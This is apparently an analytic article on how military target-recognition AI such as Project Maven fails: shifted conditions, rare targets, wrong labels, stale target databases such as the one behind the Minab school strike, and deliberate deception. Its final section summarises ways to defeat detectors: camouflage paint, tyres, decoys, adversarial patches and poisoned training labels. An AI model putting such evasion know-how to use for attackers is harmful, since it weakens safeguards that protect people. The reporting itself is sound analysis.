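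Retraining also takes a lot of labour. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. Retraining two dozen from scratch would take 240,000 images. At one minute each, labelling them would take 4,000 hours, or a working week for 100 people. That is a small job for the Pentagon but a large one for a country whose soldiers are busy fighting. Retraining would take fewer images if the models could share them or already had good general features.

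Choosing among existing models is quicker, but the best test score can overstate how well a model will work. Suppose that all 1,500 algorithms were right 30% of the time in Ukraine, and that a team tested each on 100 local images. If their mistakes were independent, the highest scorer would probably get about 45% by chance. The team would think it had found a much better model, but that model would still be right only about 30% of the time at the front. The team can avoid this mistake by testing the few highest scorers again on new images.

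The Russian columns were also an unusual target because they stood in the open, on roads, in late winter. The satellite images probably stayed useful for longer than the Avengers team's roadside footage, but a model trained mainly on tanks lined up along a road could still struggle with a tank parked in a barn.

### Maven's record since then

In the 2024 Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson reported that Maven's algorithms were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, the algorithms' accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are more than two years old, and the models have changed since.

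The accuracy figure for human analysts is valuable because Maven's developers had long struggled without one. But a fair comparison would also need the analysts' accuracy in bad conditions. If it fell from 84% to 40%, poor images would explain much of the model's decline. If it was still 80%, the images contained enough information and the model failed to use it.

Long after the Americans began using Maven in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The review does not give Maven's recall, the share of real objects it detected.

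Officials publish much more about speed. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. Speed makes accuracy more important. If 2% of approved targets are mistakes, a force makes two mistakes a day when it strikes 100 targets and 100 when it strikes 5,000.

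Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi's companion piece for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), examines the early experiments in Somalia. A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI does not show that AI caused it, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed at the same time. But the burden of proof is on those who claim that Maven saves lives, and the early results from Somalia, where operators at first unplugged the software, are unlikely to support them.

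### A new sensor and a new angle

A model can also fail even when it is used in the same country. In the US Air Force test of 2021, a target recogniser that had performed well under ideal conditions fell to about 25% accuracy, although the target was still the same general kind, a surface-to-surface missile. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer at Air Force headquarters, attributed the drop to a subtle change.

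The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles to look for all changed. A missile seen from the side is a long shape on a launcher, perhaps with a shadow beside it, while from above much of that outline disappears. The new sensor may also have had a different resolution or contrast. Because all three changed at once, the result does not show which change hurt performance. Testers could find out by trying the eight combinations of old and new sensor, old and new angle, and one or several missiles.

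Simpson worried most about the program's confidence. It was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident in its answers, or "confidently wrong", as he put it. A user who trusted that confidence would expect 10 mistakes in 100 answers and get about 75. The usual safeguards would fail too. If a unit sends an analyst every answer with a confidence below 80%, and nearly all the wrong answers score about 90%, the analyst will see almost none of the mistakes.

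If the model's confidence had fallen to 25% along with its accuracy, it would have been just as poor at recognising missiles but much safer, because its users would have noticed the problem and gone back to looking at the images themselves. Armies cannot test a model in every place before they need it there, so they depend on some sign that conditions differ from those it was trained on. The confidence score is the most obvious sign, but it gave no warning in this test.

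Simpson blamed the training data and did not want the Air Force to abandon the technology. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*) that such brittleness appears when too many training images come from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can collect more images by driving more. An air force may have many overhead images but hardly any from other angles, because nobody needed them at the time, and it cannot have Russian or Chinese missile launchers positioned for new pictures.

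Combat drones have partly solved this for Russian vehicles in Ukraine by filming them from many heights and angles. But the footage is still limited to views from the drones that Ukraine flies. An ally that wants to find the same tanks from a fast jet or a satellite would face much the same change as the Air Force did.

### Tanks that stop looking like tanks

Equipment changes during a war, even when the location and camera stay the same. Russian crews add cages and armour to their tanks mainly to survive hits, but these additions can also make a detector less accurate, even if the crews aren't trying to fool it.

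CEPA puts the cycle of innovation at the front at months, or sometimes weeks. The effect on a model depends on how quickly a modification spreads and how much it hides. Suppose that a detector finds 90% of ordinary tanks but only 50% of those with a new type of cage, and that each month crews fit the cage to a tenth of the tanks that still lack one. After t months, recall in per cent is:

recall = 50 + 40 × 0.9^t

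The model's score falls from 90% to 79% after three months, 71% after six and 61% after a year. The model itself does not change, although people sometimes describe this as the model getting worse with use. It would still score 90% on the old images, so developers need to test it on recent ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the delay before Ukraine releases data to foreign companies. In this example, if the cage appeared just after crews recorded the footage, a model trained on three-month-old footage would start at 79%. A two-week delay would lower the starting figure by about two points. The delay would matter much less for a model that only has to detect a vehicle than for one that has to name its type.

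Pierson (2026), a former head of analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, notes in *Sensing the Threat* that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank. Someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian tanks of similar shape. Models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly become obsolete at telling such similar types apart, because crews modify and disguise their vehicles. A few added plates could hide the details that distinguish the two types while leaving the vehicle recognisable as a tank.

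Wrecks also build up as a war goes on. Suppose a sector contains 100 working tanks, and a detector finds 90 of them but reports half of all wrecks as working tanks. If there are no wrecks, every tank it reports works. Once there are 300 wrecks, it reports 240 tanks, of which only 90 work, a precision of 37.5%. Combat footage has a clear advantage over peacetime images, which contain hardly any burnt-out tanks, but even footage from the first month of a war would contain too few.

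Other parts of a dataset regain their value. Snow comes back every winter, so footage from last January may teach a model more about this January's backgrounds than footage from July does, although the July footage shows newer cages. Deleting everything older than six months would discard the snow, so developers have reason to keep old footage and record its date, which lets them tell which vehicles are out of date. The small models that Ukrainian firms prefer make it easier to keep up with changes because, as CSIS found, developers train them on small datasets and can update them quickly. The firms accept that a model will age and try to make it easy to replace.

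### Do newer models transfer better?

Maven's worst failures predate today's large pretrained models, so the 30% figure from the Philippines may overstate the problem now. Pierson argues that such models already generalise across sensors and environments with fewer labelled examples, but cites an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and a Pentagon strategy document, not a test on military images. Pierson also considers the technology mature and institutions the main obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that targeting models quickly become obsolete.

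Both claims can be right if they apply to different tasks. A large model that has seen trucks in sand may well recognise one in snow, because photographs on the web show plenty of both. It is less likely to have seen a thermal image of a T-90 under a home-made cage. In simulated driving tests, pretrained features roughly doubled a simple network's success in changed conditions. This supports the optimistic view, but steering along an unfamiliar road does not require a model to distinguish one tank from another.

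Armies could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. They would collect equal amounts of labelled footage from, say, a Ukrainian summer, a Ukrainian winter and a desert, train one copy of a modern detector on each, and test every copy on new footage from all three. In each setting, the score of the copy trained on local footage would show how hard the images are, and the gap between that score and the others would show how much performance drops when a detector is trained on footage from a different setting. Repeating the experiment with daylight and thermal cameras would separate the effect of a new sensor from that of a new place. Maven's reported figures cannot separate these effects, because terrain, targets and often cameras changed together.

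### When most scenes are empty

The number of targets can also change between theatres and phases of a war, and this alone can make a good detector useless. Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 5% of scenes without a target. If a share p of all scenes contains a target, its precision is:

precision = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

Suppose testers show a target-recognition model 10,000 scenes, half of which contain a target. It raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 95%. A unit then uses it to search a quiet sector where only 2% of scenes contain a target. Among 10,000 scenes, it detects 180 of the 200 targets but also raises 490 false alarms in the 9,800 empty scenes. Its precision falls to about 27%, although it still detects 90% of targets and raises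 false alarms in 5% of empty scenes, as it did in testing.

To get back to 95% without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, or one empty scene in a thousand.

Drone crews mostly film and save what they attack, so a test set drawn from their clips may contain a target in half its scenes or more. Such a set can measure a model's recall well, but it will greatly overstate the model's precision in a search of open country, where targets are much rarer.

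Many of the empty scenes in such a collection come from the seconds before or after a vehicle appeared, so they show the same roads and tree lines as the scenes with vehicles. They may include few of the farmyards, tractors and scrap heaps that cause false alarms elsewhere, so even the 5% figure may be too low for a new area. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent empty scenes without a single false alarm. Frames from the same flight would not count as independent.

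Pierson writes that for intelligence analysts, negative examples often matter as much as correct detections. An army can collect these examples with little extra effort by saving drones' full flight recordings, including uneventful footage it might otherwise discard.

Maven's false alarms in Ukraine show the scale of the effect. Suppose the detector finds 60% of vehicles and makes ten false detections per square kilometre everywhere. Over a crowded road with 20 vehicles per square kilometre, it makes 12 correct detections for every 10 false ones, a precision of about 55%. If the vehicles disperse to one per two square kilometres, it makes only 0.3 correct detections for every 10 false ones, and precision falls to about 3%.

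People can still find targets with such a system, but they have to reject nearly everything it shows them. One officer, by contrast, described to Manson repeatedly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may be reasonable over a column of tanks, but the same habit would be dangerous in a quiet sector, where the screen looks the same and most of the boxes are wrong.

### Peacetime pictures for a war at sea

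After Ukraine, the Pentagon tried to collect the data for its next war in advance. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. Officials later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, hopes that large numbers of drones could hold off an invasion of Taiwan for about a month. If the models took as long to adapt as they did in Ukraine, they would not work properly until after that month had passed, which is a good reason to adapt them before a war starts.

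Collecting the images was harder than the Pentagon expected. For a submarine-hunting model, the team wanted data from the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft but found that the aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team eventually got P-8 data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys, ports and infrared systems.

Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can make the model lose the ship it is following. A second camera might help with that, though training on more pictures of destroyers would not help much. Manson also told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones, partly because deliveries were late and it was difficult to fit Maven's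 models to many manufacturers' systems.

Peacetime images should transfer better to wartime for ships than for tanks, because a navy can't easily change the shape of a destroyer's hull. They are less useful for anything that depends on how ships behave. In a war, ships may sail without lights, keep different distances from each other, burn or carry visible damage, and a model that relies on peacetime formations could fail on the first day. Images collected before the war can't show how often these things will happen.

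The mix of ships would change too, which could help the detector. Manson reports that some American planners expect civilian vessels to leave a declared war zone, so that nearly everything left would belong to the enemy. The detector from the earlier example finds 90% of targets and raises an alarm on 5% of everything else. Its precision would rise from 27% when 2% of ships are enemy warships to 95% when half are. But it would be no better at recognising civilian ships, so a fishing boat that had not heard the warning, or could not leave in time, would still have a 5% chance of being taken for a warship each time the detector assessed it independently.

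## What wrong labels and out-of-date records do to reliability

Developers train and test detectors on labels that people made, and some of those labels are wrong. The network learns mistakes from wrong labels in the training data, and any in the test data distort its score.

Even a system with a sound model can fail if its operational data are wrong, such as when a target database lists a building under a use that ended years ago. Someone would have to correct that entry in the database, because retraining the model would not help. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab after an error of this kind.

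### How combat footage gets wrong labels

A labelling error of a few pixels matters more when the object is small. Suppose an annotator draws a box two pixels too far right and two pixels too low. If the vehicle is 100 pixels square, the misplaced box has an overlap ratio of 0.92 with the correct one. If the vehicle is 10 pixels square, the ratio is 0.47, and a detector that placed its box perfectly would fall below the usual pass mark of 0.5.

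Other mistakes concern which objects to mark. If the instructions don't mention wrecks, one annotator may label a burnt-out tank "tank" and another may leave it unmarked, and both may be following the instructions.

In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) blame such errors more on how managers run labelling projects than on careless annotators. Many projects measure success by the number of labels or the cost of each, which rewards people for doing the easy images first. Managers usually fix the list of classes at the start, and annotators are more likely to skip an ambiguous object than to ask for a new definition. Many annotators also work without advice from soldiers or analysts. They may mark every vehicle on a road but not record whether it is abandoned, moving or modified, which is often what a commander needs to know.

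The two authors have a commercial interest in the subject and would probably benefit if armed forces spent more on careful labelling. Klawa works for Figure Eight Federal, a data-labelling company. The paper draws on both authors' work supporting large labelling projects for the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies, which few independent researchers have seen from the inside. The authors describe what goes wrong in such projects but do not say how many labels are affected.

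### Random mistakes and shared ones

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) note in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that some researchers have concluded that wrong training labels are not a major problem, partly because neural networks seem to tolerate them. This is plausible for random mistakes. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 similar frames of fuel trucks, and annotators have labelled a random 200 of them "rocket launcher". Nothing in the pictures separates these 200 from the rest, so the network does best by answering "truck" every time. It will usually be right, but its confidence will be near 0.8 because one label in five was wrong. If the drone's software discards answers with confidence below 0.85, it will discard these correct ones.

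Suppose the written instructions describe rocket launchers badly, and every annotator labels fuel trucks with a raised pipe as launchers. The pipe is visible, so the network can learn the false rule exactly, and another 10,000 frames labelled under the same instructions would only reinforce it. A larger collection reduces the harm from random mistakes but not from shared ones. Shared mistakes are likely in combat footage because a blurred thermal image misleads all annotators in the same way.

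An enemy who gained access to the labels could of course introduce such a rule on purpose.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

With two classes, and mistakes in the labels that are independent of the model's mistakes, the measured accuracy m is:

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Here a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of test labels that are wrong. The first term covers cases where the model and the label are both right. The second covers cases where both are wrong, which means they agree because only one wrong answer is possible. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%.

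Errors like these make every model that is right more than half the time look worse than it is, but don't change how the models rank. A model that is truly 90% accurate would score 86%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 5 points to 4.5. A tester who knows the error rate e can calculate a model's true accuracy a from its measured accuracy m, using a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

A test with wrong labels can rank a worse model above a better one if the worse model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose model A is actually 96% accurate and its errors are independent of the annotators', so it scores 91.4% on the same test. Model B repeats all the annotators' mistakes, which affect 5% of the images, and makes its own mistakes on another 1%. It is 94% accurate but scores 99%, so a buyer who trusted the test would choose it. Cook and Klawa likewise warn that systematic errors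 in both the training and validation data produce misleading evaluations.

Missing boxes distort a detector's scores in a different way. Suppose footage shows 100 vehicles, and annotators marked 90 but overlooked 10 well-hidden ones. A detector finds 80 of the marked vehicles and 5 of the hidden ones, and draws 5 boxes around bushes. Its true recall is 85% and its true precision is 94%. Both come out at 89% on the test, because the tester leaves the hidden vehicles out of the total and counts the 5 correct boxes around them as false alarms. Adjusting the detector to improve its test scores would teach it to ignore vehicles that the annotators had missed.

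### Finding the errors

Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every example by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to choose which examples to check. A model first estimates the probability of each class for examples whose labels it has not learned from. The method then compares these estimates with the given labels to calculate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, such as tigers and cheetahs, and so roughly how many labels are wrong. It flags that many examples, starting with those where the model's probability for another class most exceeds its probability for the given one.

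Five online workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. In the 50,000 ImageNet images commonly used for testing, the method flagged 5,440 labels and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the images. Error rates across the ten sets averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. The real rates are probably higher, because the workers didn't check examples that the method had not flagged.

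Correcting the errors did not change the models' overall ranking. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. ResNet-18, a small network, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the proportion of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that smaller models may be the better choice where labels are poor. Ukrainian firms prefer small models for other reasons, but this might be a further advantage.

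If Ukraine's five million labelled frames had the same error rate as ImageNet, about 300,000 would be mislabelled. The true rate could be lower, because people with combat experience annotate the footage, or higher, because a vehicle in a tree line is harder to recognise than a tiger in a web photograph.

Confident learning would probably miss many errors in such footage. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but annotators are much more likely to mislabel a tank under a net than one on a road. It also finds errors only where the model's prediction differs from the label, so it will not flag a vehicle that both the model and the annotator missed.

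Human checking also has limits. The five workers reached no majority on 598 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, and even unanimous corrections were occasionally wrong. If an object appears as a smudge in a thermal image, five people may agree only because they are guessing from the same shape. They would need other evidence to identify it, such as a closer view from a second drone or a report from soldiers who reached the spot.

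### When people dispute the category

People can disagree about what a category should include, and better pictures cannot settle that. They may agree on someone's identity and job, for example, but not on whether that person is a combatant. The best-known military example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

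According to Abraham, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in the training examples. Training on the way these people communicated made the system more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

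This differs from an accidental labelling error, because whoever chose the examples may have meant to include those people. Rescue workers probably phone many people, move about during air strikes and contact officials, as do doctors, journalists and municipal engineers. A model that has learned to associate these patterns with militancy may give all of them higher scores, including people whom nobody on the team would have labelled militants.

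A loose definition can also go unnoticed in an accuracy figure. Abraham reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people flagged had such a link, but 150 of those 900 were civil servants or rescue workers with no military role. The system would be 90% accurate if any link to Hamas counted and 75% accurate if only a military role did, even though every check was correct.

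The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the training examples. If analysts checked each name thoroughly against a narrow definition, they could have caught many of the errors that a loose definition introduced. But Abraham's sources said the checks often lasted about 20 seconds, which would be enough to confirm that a target was male but hardly enough to establish his occupation.

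### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The news site Drop Site News reported at least 156 dead, of whom 120 were children and 26 were teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Iranian Red Crescent put the total at 175. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* noted that the US government had not confirmed any figure.

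The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2018, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings were visible from space. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing, according to a Reuters investigation carried by TimesLIVE, *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026).

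The American target record still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and written remarks about them in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the analyst entered them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and they never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years without updating the database.

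The New York Times had reported that the targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the age of the images may not fully explain the mistake, because the painted walls and playground were already visible by 2018. At least one analyst had recognised that the site had changed. American intelligence already had this information but failed to move it from one database to another.

### Databases that age

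The official record is in a database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and is often updated by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress, said in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". A partly automated successor, MARS, is in use but years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. A single mistake in MIDB can therefore affect both lists. A school recorded as a naval facility could be listed as a target and is unlikely to be on the no-strike list.

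Records tend to be oldest where nobody expected to fight. In the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times. A simple calculation gives an idea of what that can mean. If each site has a chance h of changing its use in any year, the share of records that are wrong after t years without an update is:

share wrong = 1 − (1 − h)^t

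If h is 1%, about 10% of the records are wrong after ten years and 18% after twenty. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as listing a depot as a barracks because it used to be one. Even so, a list of 1,000 targets with ten-year-old records would contain nearly 100 sites that no longer served their recorded purpose.

Updating target records is slow. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American staff needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. If they had managed 3,000 a year, updating the 1,000 sites struck on the first day in Iran would have taken four months. The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

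The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for both databases, did not directly answer questions about the mislabelled school or the delays to MARS. A spokesperson said the agency's analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with military commands.

### Checks that could have caught the error

American doctrine offers commanders an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step before the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it began vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify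 its intelligence.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review was not required, but it had become routine. The officials who described the investigation to the Los Angeles Times could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

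How much repeated reviews help depends on whether the reviewers consult anything other than the record. If three independent reviews each catch 70% of outdated entries, only about 3% (0.3³) get past all three. If all three reviewers look at the same database entry and the same old image, they will tend to miss the same cases, and up to 30% can get through. The repeated reviews of the building in Minab after 2019 may have shared sources in this way.

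### AI's part in the strike

Staff entered the school's uncorrected record into Maven along with those of other possible targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. According to Air Force Times, Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, a language model that helps rank targets by strategic importance. If Claude or another program ranked the site, it would have ranked the school as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, because the record described it as one. The published accounts do not show which part of the software, if any, moved the school up the list.

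Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Semafor blamed people, not AI, for the outdated records.

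Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calls the strike a "man-machine failure" and attributes it to an obsession with speed. He calculates that at around 500 targets a day, each would get slightly less than three minutes of attention. This assumes that staff handled the targets one at a time, but several teams working at once could have spent longer on each. Still, the investigation supports his emphasis on speed. Preparing target lists used to take staff hours, which gave people more time to notice that something was wrong. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into minutes.

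These accounts conflict less than the argument over blame makes it seem. Software can work exactly as designed and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it does more. None of the accounts describes a training-data failure. A better-trained model could have processed the same entry correctly and still recommended the school, because adding combat footage to its training data would not have changed the entry.

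The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In October, officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the investigation therefore comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

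The most detailed official finding so far comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The American failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission, which is not a court, interviewed 73 people for its report on Iran and used satellite images and video. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the White House dismissed the report.

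According to the Straits Times' account of the UN findings, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the United States also relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Neither the Times of Israel's account nor the UN's own news summary in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) includes this. If it is correct, planners also acted on a recent report that they had not properly verified, and updating the old record might not have been enough to stop the strike.

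### Software that looks for old records

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work. Some targeting experts also hope to see this intelligence automatically compared with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon began a project along these lines in June.

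Using software to flag out-of-date records is promising because the software doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are dangerously out of date, and a program flags 8 of them along with 5% of the other 990. Analysts would then have about 58 records to examine closely, which is feasible even in a hurry. But two dangerous records would remain among the 942 unflagged ones, and people might examine those less carefully than before. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven to make such checks before it had this function.

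An outdated record can also become a wrong label. A developer might label satellite images automatically by looking up each site in the target database. The training data would then include images of Minab, with its painted walls and football pitch, labelled as a naval facility. If enough records had the same fault, a model could learn to associate playgrounds with military bases. Correcting the database would not fix this, because the error would remain in the model until somebody corrected the labels and retrained it.

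## How an enemy can exploit or corrupt the data

The outdated record that sent missiles to the school in Minab was an accident, but an enemy can also cause such errors on purpose. It can present a trained model with something its training data did not cover, or it can poison the training data so that the model learns a mistake. Russia has openly used the first method in Ukraine, with cheap materials such as paint and nets. No army is publicly known to have poisoned another army's training data, so the evidence on poisoning comes from laboratories.

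### Stripes, tyres and decoys

Russian trucks with zebra stripes began to appear in Ukraine around the end of May 2026. Ukrainian drones were then hitting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training images would affect a detector's performance. Stripes hide the forest green that a network may have learned to rely on and break up the truck's outline. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this reliance on very specific features "brittleness".

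Developers could try to make the detector less dependent on colour, but De Cubber warned that a detector trained on military buses should not start reporting school buses. On a road that military and civilian vehicles share, a model that accepts any lorry-shaped object, whatever its paint, would detect the striped trucks but also many civilian ones.

They could also retrain the model on striped trucks. Todd Humphreys, who heads the Texas laboratory's work on the subject, told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images and that Russia could then change the paint again. One truck had already appeared with black and white swirls.

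It is unclear how well the stripes work, because nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) doubted that the stripes would affect the software in current attack drones. According to an expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera. Ordinary paint does not hide a hot engine from a thermal camera. Brave1 told RFE/RL only that both sides keep adapting.

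Ordinary camouflage may matter more than any new pattern. According to Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage, but he did not break this down by type of camouflage.

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres on their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were there to shield the planes. At a CSIS event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used them as an example of how to confuse software that detects planes from above. With tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (reported by Business Insider).

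Moore gave no figures, and the tyres may have been meant to defeat a different kind of system. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* links them to missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored picture. Such a missile need not contain a trained detector. Tyres could defeat it because the stored picture shows bare wings, but that would not show that they also defeat a network trained on images of thousands of aircraft.

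Decoys can fool a model that has learned to tell tanks from trucks but has never had to tell a tank from a good copy. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Suppose an army has 50 tanks and sets out 100 decoys, and the other side's detector reports 90% of the tanks and 60% of the decoys. Of its 105 alarms, 60 are false. If the other side attacked every one with a Hornet, a US-made drone that reportedly costs $6,000, it would waste $360,000 on the decoys.

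### Patterns designed by computer

Researchers have also designed patterns to defeat detectors, including printed sheets called adversarial patches. These patterns are possible because training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, including textures that a person would ignore. A patch that strongly triggers the wrong features can outweigh the shape of the vehicle beneath it.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested patches on three real cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average score for the cars fell by 25% to about 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the software discards anything below 0.5, a 25% reduction lowers the score to about 0.68 and the car is still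 detected, while an 80% reduction lowers it to 0.18 and the car is missed.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had complete knowledge of the detector and designed each patch with images of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. They also did not test printed random patterns on the real cars, although random patterns inserted digitally into images cut the scores by 22% to 51%. Some of the effect on real cars may therefore have come from covering part of the roof rather than from the patch's design.

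*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds new digital tests but reports physical results that Du and colleagues had already published. In the digital tests, a designed roof patch reduced average precision from 56% to 6%, but a random patch produced most of that drop, reducing it to 20%.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, took this problem more seriously. They compared every designed decal with a control of the same size, and restricted the design to colours their printer could reproduce. In simulation, the decals seemed to defeat four detectors in 3% to 7% of cases, but the controls did so in 1% to 5%. The design itself added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate.

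The decals worked better on some segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Viewed from nearly overhead, the decals succeeded against one such model 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. This is partly because a decal spans fewer pixels from farther away, and the attacker does not control the camera's height or lens. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. From twice the height with the same lens, it is about 18 pixels wide, and the finer parts of the pattern blur together.

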